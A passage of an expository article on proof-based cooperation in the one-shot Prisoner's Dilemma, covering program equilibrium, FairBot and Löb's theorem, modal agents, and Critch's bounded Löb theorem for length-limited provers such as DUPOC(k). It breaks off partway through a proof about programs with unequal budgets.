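# Proof-based cooperation between programs with limited and fallible reasoning

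## How can two programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have gotten 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

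The threat of retaliation can keep players cooperating when they meet repeatedly, but a game played once has no later round in which to retaliate. Researchers in open-source game theory look for cooperation in one-shot games by letting the players see each other's methods of deciding.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the standard formulation, called the program game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. The players then collect the payoffs for the two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Every program must reach an answer whatever opponent it faces, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

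CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and both ignore their input. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, two DefectBots still form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Access to source code can therefore add better equilibria, but it doesn't remove mutual defection.

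### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the opponent's. If the two texts are the same, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It relies on an idea of von Neumann's that every programmer now takes for granted, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file which other programs can read. (A program can also obtain its own text, by a standard trick that programmers call quining.)

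Suppose both players submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the copy-checker defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

The argument that players must defect fails in the program game because a player who changes their program may also change what the other program does. In the original game, changing one's action leaves the other player's action the same. Tennenholtz also applied copy-checking programs to games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any game, a suitable copy-checking program supports any outcome, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. That minimum is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

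Howard and McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, according to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), who named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two CliqueBots stop cooperating if a comment is added to one of them, an example used in *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject. The comment doesn't affect what the program computes, but the texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with a functionally identical program that has different formatting.

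The equilibrium therefore requires two players to submit the same text, character for character, even if they have never spoken, and the program game gives them no way to agree on one. A programmer can add a list of acceptable opponents, but then has to foresee them all and work out in advance which ones to accept. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine on its own whether an opponent was worth cooperating with.

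The obvious way for a program to find out what its opponent will do is to run it, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. Later researchers fixed this by having each program skip the simulation with some small probability, so that the chain eventually stops. The other solution is for a program to try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it.

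### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The original version has no limit on the length of the proofs it may consider.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because a short proof shows that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because there is no proof of cooperation to find. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though the definition looks circular in this case, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Explaining why they cooperate takes some logic.

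A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from those already obtained. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it. The usual system in this field is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

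PA is about numbers, but numbers can encode texts, including source code and proofs. This means "program X cooperates when it reads program Y" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. For any sentence p, so can the statement that some number encodes a valid PA proof of p. Logicians abbreviate that statement as □p and read it "p is provable". Levine stresses that □p differs from the remark that PA proves p. The remark is made about PA from outside the system, while □p is a sentence in PA's own language and can be a line in a PA proof.

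PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. So for every sentence p, the implication □p → p ("if PA proves p, then p") is true, but PA does not prove all of these implications. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. PA can therefore prove that its proofs of p are reliable only when it proves p anyway.

Löb's theorem is strong enough to imply Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Let p be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □p → p means that PA is consistent, that is, that PA proves no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove the contradiction and so be inconsistent.

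The proof of Löb's theorem is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it in full. It uses three facts about the box:

- If PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
- PA proves that if p → q and p are both provable, then so is q.
- PA proves □p → □□p: whatever is provable is provably provable.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, by which one can construct a sentence that refers to its own provability. Choose B so that PA proves B equivalent to "□B → p". In words, B is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then p". Now assume that PA proves □p → p, and reason inside PA:

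1. If B is provable, then □B → p is provable, because PA proves the two equivalent.
2. If B is provable, then □B is provable too, by the third fact.
3. From these two, if B is provable, then p is provable. That is, □B → □p.
4. By the assumption □p → p, it follows that □B → p.
5. But □B → p is equivalent to B. So PA has proved B.
6. Since PA proves B, it proves □B, by the first fact. Line 4 then gives p.

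The cooperation of two FairBots now takes only a few lines. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B now be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can read off from the two source codes how each program works:

- □B → A, since the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does.
- □A → B, since the second does likewise.

Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by the two lines above both programs cooperate, meaning that A and B both hold. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs therefore find the proofs they are searching for, and each player gets 2. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

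The derivation needs only the fact that a proof of joint cooperation would cause both programs to cooperate. From this conditional, Löb's theorem lets us conclude that they do cooperate. The derivation never works through the regress in which the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on.

The same reasoning does not establish mutual defection, even though both programs would be following their code if neither found a proof and both defected. Barasz and colleagues explain that a program cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when it finds none. To run Löb's argument for defection, PA would have to prove that if mutual defection is provable, both programs defect. But even if mutual defection is provable, the programs defect only if PA does not also prove that they cooperate, and ruling that out requires the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove its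 own consistency, so the argument fails.

FairBot avoids CliqueBot's weakness because the derivation uses only what the programs do, so differences in comments, variable names and even programming language don't matter. The two FairBots can also search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues show that they still cooperate if some common system supports Löb's argument and each program's own system proves everything the common one does. Two systems can meet this condition even if they contradict each other on other matters.

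### Computing what the programs do

Finding a new proof for every pair of programs would be tedious. Barasz and colleagues avoided this by identifying a family of programs whose play one can calculate.

FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □(X cooperates with FairBot). A modal agent is any program whose choice can be described by a formula of this kind, built with "and", "or" and "not" from statements about what the opponent does against it, and perhaps against certain simpler modal agents, with every such statement inside a box. ("Modal" is the logicians' word for operators like the box.) CooperateBot and DefectBot are trivial examples. PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot that also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, is a modal agent too. CliqueBot is not, because a modal agent responds in the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike, and CliqueBot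 treats a copy of itself with an added comment differently from an exact copy.

The requirement that everything sit inside a box ensures that the definitions of two modal agents always fix exactly one pair of actions. Without it, one could write a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent defects. A match between two such programs would have no symmetrical solution, and a match between one of them and a program that copies its opponent's action would have no solution at all. *A primer on provability logic*, a post written for people working on these agents, presents the underlying theorem that self-referring definitions of this kind always have a solution and that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

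To find the solution, one works through a series of numbered levels, starting at 0, and asks at each level what the two programs do. Two rules govern the boxes:

- At level 0, every boxed statement counts as true.
- At any later level, a boxed statement counts as true if the statement inside the box held at all lower levels.

The first rule is a special case of the second, since level 0 has no lower levels at which a statement could fail. Both come from the standard semantics of provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models made of "worlds", in which □p holds at a world if p holds at every world accessible from it. Here the worlds form a single chain, and the worlds accessible from each one are those below it.

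When FairBot plays against FairBot, both cooperate at every level. At level 0, the boxed statement "the opponent cooperates with me" counts as true for both, so both cooperate. At level 1, the boxed statement is true again because the opponent cooperated at level 0, so both cooperate. At level 2, it is true because the opponent cooperated at levels 0 and 1, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

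Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, because even the false statement "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable there. DefectBot defects at every level, including level 0. Because the statement is false at level 0, it doesn't count as provable at any higher level, so FairBot defects from level 1 on.

Some matches take more levels to settle. Barasz and colleagues describe a deliberately perverse program, TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if it proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot's move against FairBot therefore depends on the match just worked out, between FairBot and DefectBot. FairBot cooperated with DefectBot only at level 0, so TrollBot's box is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2. TrollBot thus cooperates with FairBot only at levels 0 and 1, so FairBot's box is true through level 2 and false from level 3.

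| Match (first program's action, then the second's) | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot, TrollBot | C, C | C, C | C, D | D, D |

The last column gives the actions that the programs really take. There is always a last column because a modal agent's behaviour on this chain must eventually become constant, a fact that *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses in its proofs. Any statement about a match between two modal agents reduces to some combination of sentences like "a contradiction is provable" and "it is provable that a contradiction is provable". The first counts as true only at level 0, the second only at levels 0 and 1, and each further "it is provable that" makes the sentence count as true for one more level. Since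 PA is sound, all of these sentences are in fact false. High enough up the chain, all the ones that matter for the match also count as false, and from there the calculation agrees with the facts.

The lower levels matter because PA proves a statement about these matches exactly when it holds at every level. Mutual cooperation between FairBots holds at every level, so PA proves it. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true but fails at level 0, so PA does not prove it. Proving it would mean proving that FairBot's search finds nothing, and therefore that PA does not prove a certain falsehood. That would establish that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

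The method also shows that some designs that look sensible fail. Suppose a cautious FairBot cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates and, in addition, PA is consistent. Two such programs defect against each other, even though PA is consistent. At level 0 "PA is consistent" counts as false, so both defect. At every higher level, each finds the other's defection at level 0, so both defect again. *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion, claims to classify the simplest modal agents, which consult no third party and put no box inside another. By that count, only four of them, up to logical equivalence, never cooperate with a defector, and FairBot is the only one of the four that cooperates with itself. FairBot is no longer unique if boxes may contain boxes. A program that cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable also cooperates with itself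 and never with a defector, but it differs from FairBot.

All this can be automated. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the work, reports a Haskell program that efficiently computes the actions of two modal agents. The program determines from the formulas which proofs exist in PA, without searching for them.

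### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. DefectBot is unexploitable, but only because it never cooperates with anyone. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. So whenever FairBot cooperates, the opponent does too, and FairBot's player never ends up with 0.

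Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. A player could get more than 2 against FairBot only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, which would earn 3. No program can do this, so submitting FairBot is already a best reply. Cooperation also depends much less on the exact program than it does with CliqueBot, since many different programs earn 2 against FairBot. CooperateBot is one of them, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault because FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. They introduced PrudentBot to get the extra point.

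Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, and a FairBot that searches for proofs in a consistent but unsound system can be exploited. Suppose we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is still consistent, because PA cannot refute the added axiom. Suppose also that FairBot searches for proofs in this new system, and its opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. PA proves none, so the opponent defects. But the new system proves that PA does prove a contradiction, and hence that the opponent cooperates. FairBot accepts the proof, cooperates, and gets 0. Its reasoning contained no contradiction or invalid step, but it led to a false statement about what a program would do. As Levine notes, FairBot is safe as long as PA proves no falsehoods about the outputs of the programs in question, even if it proves falsehoods about other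 things.

### Two idealisations

These results assume an unlimited search for proofs. FairBot defects when no proof of cooperation exists, but checking proofs one after another can never establish that, because the next one might succeed. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are computationally intractable and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. They call this a conceptual simplification and add that, with the right parameters, the theorems hold for bounded versions, because there are forms of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, addressed the bounded case because any real system capable of self-reference has limited memory and processing power. If a real FairBot finds no proof, it must eventually stop searching and choose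 an action, having established only that no proof exists up to a certain length.

The other idealisation is that the reasoning never goes wrong. PA has to be sound, and the program that searches for proofs in it has to accept all and only valid ones. FairBot's protection against defectors depends on this assumption, because a single false proof that its opponent cooperates would make it cooperate with a defector. Cooperation between FairBots also depends on it, because Löb's theorem requires the three facts about the box, which hold for provability in PA. If a program sometimes accepts bad proofs or overlooks good ones, "this program accepts a proof of p" is a different statement from "p is provable", and the three facts may not hold for the program's acceptance of proofs.

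## Does this cooperation survive a limit on proof length?

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DUPOC(k) ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), a FairBot whose budget k is the maximum length, in symbols, of the proofs it considers. It goes through all strings up to that length in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k). It cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects.

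The list is finite, so DUPOC(k) always halts and needs no oracle. It is also unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason that FairBot is, though a budget that is too small can make it miss a chance to cooperate.

Two simple opponents, DefectBot and CooperateBot, ignore their input. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot whatever its budget, as FairBot does. Against CooperateBot, DUPOC(10) defects because a proof has to contain the sentence it proves, and "CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(10)" is longer than 10 symbols. With a large enough budget, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out by hand a fully rigorous proof of the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects, and that in any reasonable proof language it would fit into a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages.

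The outcome is much harder to see when DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself. Each program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). It cooperates only if it finds a proof that it cooperates.

### The tempting answer

Most people who think about this conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues describe three arguments that lead to this conclusion. They present the arguments for a mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, but the arguments also apply to DUPOC(k).

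One way to approach the question is to reduce it to the same question for smaller budgets, as one might solve a repeated game by working back from the last round. This fails because DUPOC(k) doesn't refer to DUPOC(k − 1) or any other program with a smaller budget. The question therefore seems intractable, in which case there is no short proof that settles it and both programs defect.

Another argument for defection starts from the fact that both outcomes look consistent. The programs could cooperate because a proof of cooperation exists and its conclusion is true, or defect because no such proof exists. But they are deterministic and must return one action or the other, so if nobody can write down a short proof either way, they defect.

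The most popular argument that cooperation can't survive a length limit is based on an infinite regress. To cooperate, the first program must prove that the second one cooperates. The second cooperates only if it proves that the first does, so the first must prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on. A proof that followed this whole chain would be infinitely long, so it wouldn't fit within any limit.

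Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Nearly all of them wrongly predicted defection, usually because of the regress. The figure was about 95%, but the count was informal, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

For large k, the two programs cooperate. In the blog post *osgt is weird*, Critch calls the proof they find "a super-weird finite proof of cooperation".

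DUPOC(k) never runs its opponent, so it avoids the regress that would arise if the programs simulated each other. It only checks strings, which is a finite computation that starts no further searches. Whether one of those strings is a valid proof is fixed before either program starts. Cooperation therefore depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, and such a proof need not follow the regress step by step. In the unbounded case, Löb's theorem gave a proof that avoided the regress. The remaining question is whether that proof, or a similar one, fits into k symbols.

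### Why one fixed limit is not enough

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □p → p also proves p. The obvious bounded version would replace □p with □ₙp, which means "p has a proof of at most n symbols". Under this version, a system that proves □ₙp → p for some particular n would also prove p.

A consistent system can prove □ₙp → p without proving p. Take n to be 1,000 and let p be the contradiction 0 = 1. There are finitely many strings of at most 1,000 symbols, so the system can check them all and verify that none is a proof of 0 = 1. It therefore proves that □ₙp is false. An implication with a false first half is true, so the system also proves □ₙp → p. But because it is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1.

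The same argument works for every sentence p and every fixed n. If p has a proof of at most n symbols, the system proves p and therefore the implication. If p has no such proof, the system can check that, and the implication again follows. So the system can prove the implication for any fixed limit, whether or not p is provable. This can't happen in the unbounded theorem, because no finite check can cover proofs of every length.

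A proof by exhaustive checking is enormously longer than n, so we could exclude such proofs by requiring the implication to have a proof that is short compared with n. Critch does this by replacing the single sentence p with a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and letting the limit on proof length grow with k. He then requires a single proof of the implication that covers every k. This proof has a fixed length, so it becomes short compared with the limit as k grows.

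Exhaustive checking can't produce such a proof, because it would need a separate check for each k. The counterexample also no longer works. If p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k, then a single proof covering all k would establish that no proof of any length derives a contradiction, which means the system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

DUPOC(k) fits this scheme well because its source code is the same for every k apart from the number itself. Let p(k) be the sentence "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This follows from the code in the same way for every k, so a single proof establishes the implication for all k.

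### The bounded theorem

Critch published the parametric bounded Löb theorem in a preprint (2016) and then in a logic journal, as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). The theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable k and an increasing computable function f, where f(k) is the limit on proof length for each k. Critch and colleagues use the theorem in the following form.

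Suppose that there is a number k₁ such that the system proves:

- for every k above k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Suppose also that f(k) grows fast enough, in a sense that the proof will make clear. Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves:

- for every k above k₂, p(k).

For two copies of DUPOC(k), the limit f(k) is k and k₁ is 0. By the theorem, there is some k₂ for which the system proves that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself whenever k is above k₂. Since the system is sound, the two copies do cooperate for every such k.

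For every k above k₂, the system has a proof of this cooperation that is short enough for the programs to find. We know this because the programs do cooperate, and DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a proof of at most k symbols.

The function f is useful when the programs need some room to work with what they find. Suppose the two players submit versions of DUPOC(k) with different variable names, so that the texts differ. Let p(k) now be "both programs cooperate". From a proof of p(k), each program can get a proof that the other one cooperates, but only by adding a line or two. If we set f(k) to k/2, the added lines have the other half of the budget to fit into, which is plenty once k is large. So a proof of p(k) within k/2 symbols would make both programs cooperate, and the theorem applies. Critch and colleagues use the same device to show that DUPOC(k) cooperates with a program of a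 different design. The advantage of FairBot over the copy-checking CliqueBot therefore survives the limit. (What happens when the two budgets differ is a separate question.)

### What each step costs

The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem, but keeps an account of how many symbols each step adds. Three kinds of step matter.

- Applying a general result to one case. If the system has a proof of N symbols that something holds for every k, then it has a proof for any particular k of about C + 2N + log k symbols. This allows for the general proof, its conclusion restated for the chosen k, and the number k itself. C is a constant, and log k, to base 2, is roughly the number of binary digits in k.
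- Combining two proofs. A proof of q → r with a symbols and a proof of q with b symbols together give a proof of r with about a + b symbols, plus the room to write r down.
- Proving that a proof exists. If q has a proof of n symbols, then □ₙq has a proof of at most E(n) symbols. This new proof encodes the old one and verifies that each of its steps is valid. The function E measures how much a proof grows in the process, and Critch calls it the proof expansion function.

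The system has to be able to prove these facts about itself, since most of the argument takes place inside it.

We also need a self-referring sentence. In the proof of Löb's theorem this was a sentence B equivalent to "if B is provable, then p". Here it is a formula ψ(k) with a limit built in:

- ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k)".

The limit m is smaller than k and grows with k at a rate we can choose. Critch proves a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a parameter, which gives ψ(k) and a single proof that the equivalence holds for every k.

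### The proof

Take p(k) to be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", so that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k by the way the program works. Now reason inside the system:

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols.
2. By the equivalence, "□ₘψ(k) → p(k)" also has a proof. It is longer than m only by the cost of applying the equivalence to this particular k, which is a constant plus a small multiple of log k.
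3. The supposition also means that □ₘψ(k) has a proof, of at most E(m) symbols.
4. Combining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about m + E(m), plus a constant and a small multiple of log k.
5. If k is large enough, this total is at most k. Then DUPOC(k) finds the proof and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 have shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) amounts to. So the system has proved ψ(k), for every k above some point, in one proof of some fixed length N.
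7. Applied to a particular k, this general proof gives a proof of ψ(k) with about C + 2N + log k symbols. If k is large enough, that is at most m. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most m symbols.
8. Step 7 establishes what step 1 supposed, and therefore p(k) follows.

By step 7 we have discharged the supposition in step 1 with an actual proof, so it does not start the regress. The argument uses the programs' behavior only in step 5, where a short proof of cooperation leads them to cooperate.

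The limit m has to satisfy two demands. Step 5 needs m to be small enough that m + E(m) and the extra symbols fit into k. Step 7 needs m to be large enough to hold C + 2N + log k symbols. We can meet both when k is large, because C and N don't change as k grows, and log k grows very slowly. (N does depend on the rule we choose for calculating m from k, since that rule appears in ψ(k), but once we have chosen the rule, N is fixed.)

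This gives the growth condition in the theorem. The length allowed for the proof encoded in step 3 must eventually exceed every multiple of log k, and the encoded version must still fit within the budget f(k). So f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) for every constant c. If encoding only multiplies a proof's length by a constant, f(k) only has to eventually exceed every multiple of log k. DUPOC(k) easily meets this condition because its f(k) is k.

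Critch and colleagues define the condition a little too loosely, asking only that f(k) exceed some multiple of log k. If f(k) were a tiny fraction of log k, a proof of f(k) symbols wouldn't have room for the number k, so p(k) could never have a proof that short. The implication in the theorem would then hold trivially even for false p(k). This slip doesn't affect their results, since their programs all have limits such as k or k/2.

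They also concede that the proof may be unsatisfying, because it is hard to say what ψ(k) means in terms of the two programs. They conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more direct, self-referential proof. It would begin with "this proof is a proof of p", from which it follows that p is provable, and p then follows from the assumption □p → p. They list the existence of such a proof as an open problem and suggest what it might look like outside mathematics. In their example, two institutions inspect each other's rules and find that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. They then sign a document which predicts that both will cooperate. The prediction comes true when they read it, even though the document isn't a contract and nobody enforces it.

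### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has published the constants for a real proof system, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that:

- the general proof in step 6 has N = 50,000 symbols;
- C is 100, so that applying the general proof to a particular k costs about 100 + 100,000 + log k symbols;
- encoding a proof makes it three times as long, so that E(m) = 3m;
- we set m to k/8.

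| | Budget k = 100,000 | Budget k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit m in ψ(k) | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| Length of the proof of ψ(k) in step 7 | 100,117 | 100,120 |
| Does it fit into m? | No | Yes |

With a budget of 100,000, the proof of ψ(k) is far longer than m and slightly longer than the whole budget, so the argument fails at step 7.

With a budget of 1,000,000, the proof of ψ(k) fits. Step 5 must fit too, and there m and E(m) come to 125,000 + 375,000 = 500,000 symbols. The proof of the equivalence in step 2 is part of the general proof, so applying it adds at most about another 100,120. Even with some extra symbols for writing down conclusions, the total stays well below 1,000,000, so DUPOC(1,000,000) cooperates with itself.

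With these constants, the argument works for budgets of about 801,000 or more, where an eighth of the budget is enough to hold the proof of ψ(k). Raising the budget from 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000,000 adds only 20 symbols to that proof, because k has 20 more binary digits.

This argument fails at 100,000, but that doesn't show that DUPOC(100,000) defects against itself. There might be a shorter proof of cooperation that works another way.

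### What the proof system must be able to do

Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about efficiency that the theorem depends on: the proof system can express any computable function, it can write the number k using a number of symbols proportional to log k, it allows abbreviations within proofs, and encoding a proof makes it longer by at most a constant factor.

The result fails without the assumption that the system can write numbers compactly. If it had to write k as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the number alone would take more than k symbols, so no proof within the budget could even name DUPOC(k). In binary, 1,000,000 takes only 20 digits.

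The assumption about encoding proofs is the most substantial. Critch and colleagues justify it by noting that a computer can check proofs in realistic systems in time proportional to their length. This makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't prove that the system itself can check proofs in so few symbols. For a specific system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions, Duclaux and colleagues proved that the encoded version of an n-symbol proof grows no faster than about n¹⁶. This is much worse than a constant factor, but it is enough because the argument requires encoding only proofs of m symbols, and we can let m grow so slowly that m¹⁶ eventually falls far below k.

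They checked their version of the theorem, and the cooperation of DUPOC(k) with itself, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The unbounded proof needed one line for "whatever is provable is provably provable", but the version with proof lengths took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. To trust the result, a reader has to trust Lean, as well as an existing library of formalised logic and ten definitions that the project adds to it, but doesn't have to read those 96,000 lines, because the computer has checked them.

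So there is little doubt that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate when k is large. Critch had already concluded in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that infinite computational resources were not the cause of proof-based programs' strange behaviour.

### How large is large enough?

The theorem proves that a threshold k₂ exists without giving its value. In principle, one could find a value by writing out the full general proof in a particular system, counting its symbols and working out the function E exactly. Duclaux and colleagues don't do this, even though they have a concrete system. Some of their steps use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without indicating its length.

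The known bound on E is also too weak to give a useful number. In the invented example, m had to be at least 100,000. If encoding a proof of that length raised the number of symbols to the sixteenth power, the encoded proof would have about 10⁸⁰ symbols, and the budget would have to be larger still. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual increase may be far smaller. If it is closer to the constant factor that Critch and colleagues assume, the threshold could be quite modest. The published results don't establish how large the increase is.

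Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a more radical worry that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the familiar numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of "non-standard" structures, which contain these numbers and further elements larger than all of them. A reasoner that knows only the axioms can't tell which structure it is in. Stevens argued that if the threshold were one of the extra elements, no real program could have a budget above it, and the promised cooperation would never happen.

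This objection fails because we choose the threshold from outside the proof system, after looking at the proof. It would be serious if the threshold existed only according to the system, but N is the number of symbols in an actual finite text, and k₂ is an ordinary number that we could calculate from N and the other constants. DUPOC(k) also searches ordinary finite strings. The system then proves a statement about all k above k₂, and non-standard structures play no role.

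When k is above the threshold, two copies of DUPOC(k) are a program equilibrium, as two FairBots are, and each player gets 2. But suppose that k is large enough for the easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates and too small for any proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself. Then two copies of DUPOC(k) defect against each other, and each player gets 1. Either player could have gotten 2 by submitting CooperateBot, which ignores its opponent, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

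Even if a player knew the threshold, finding a proof could take too long, because the theorem limits the proof's length but not the time needed to find it. The code that Critch and colleagues give tries strings made from 100 different characters, so there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of exactly one million symbols. They acknowledge that the search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call the search finite but impractical, and they establish how the programs behave without running it.

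## What happens when one program can reason further than the other?

In the match between two copies of DUPOC(k), the programs had equal budgets and searched for proofs in the same system. A program can be stronger than its opponent by having a larger budget, a proof system with more axioms, or enough computing power to run the opponent to the end and see what it does. A larger budget and extra axioms do not prevent cooperation, but the ability to run the opponent can, depending on what the program does with the result.

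### Unequal budgets

Suppose DUPOC(m) plays against DUPOC(n), where n is much larger than m. Both programs are unexploitable, so either both cooperate or both defect. DUPOC(n) therefore can't use its larger budget to exploit DUPOC(m), and the only remaining question is whether the two still cooperate.

Critch showed in his 2016 preprint that a wide class of programs cooperate whenever both programs' proof budgets are above a common threshold, however unequal the budgets are. DUPOC(n) considers proofs that DUPOC(m) will never reach, but DUPOC(m) only has to prove that DUPOC(n) cooperates, and it can do this without following DUPOC(n)'s search.

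The programs in this class satisfy a condition that Critch calls G-fairness. G is an increasing function that gives a program some extra budget, depending on the length of its opponent's source code. A program with budget k is G-fair if the proof system proves the following about it:

- if "the opponent cooperates with this program" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code, then this program cooperates.

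A G-fair program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It may also cooperate without one, so CooperateBot is G-fair. DUPOC(k) becomes G-fair if we extend its search from k symbols to k + G(ℓ). CliqueBot is not G-fair, because it defects against every program that isn't an exact copy of it, regardless of what can be proved about that program. PrudentBot isn't either, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove.

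Programs need the extra budget because a proof about the opponent has to specify the opponent, including its budget n. If n is a trillion, writing it takes 40 binary digits, a tiny part of a budget of a million. But if n has more than m digits, DUPOC(m) can't write down the sentence it is trying to prove, so it defects, even if m is more than enough for it to cooperate with a copy of itself. Adding a fixed number of symbols to the budget wouldn't solve this, because the next opponent's n could be longer. An allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's source code would, because that code contains n.

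Critch requires the allowance G(ℓ) to be greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) grows fast enough for the bounded Löb theorem but more slowly than k. If encoding a proof makes it longer by at most a constant factor, we can take f(k) = (log k)², and then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is sufficient. An opponent with 500 symbols of source code would then add 1,750,000 symbols to the search. G(ℓ) would have to be a higher power of ℓ if we assumed only the polynomial bound on encoding that Duclaux and colleagues proved.

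Under these conditions, any two G-fair designs A and B have a threshold r such that A with budget m and B with budget n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

To prove this, Critch has to deal with two budgets, while the bounded Löb theorem has only one parameter. He lets p(k) be the sentence "A and B cooperate with each other for all budgets m and n above k". The argument then runs as follows, for large k:

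1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.
2. Apply this proof to a particular m, and apply the result to a particular n. This gives a proof that A cooperates with B and B with A. Each application roughly doubles the length, so the new proof has about 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n symbols, plus a constant.
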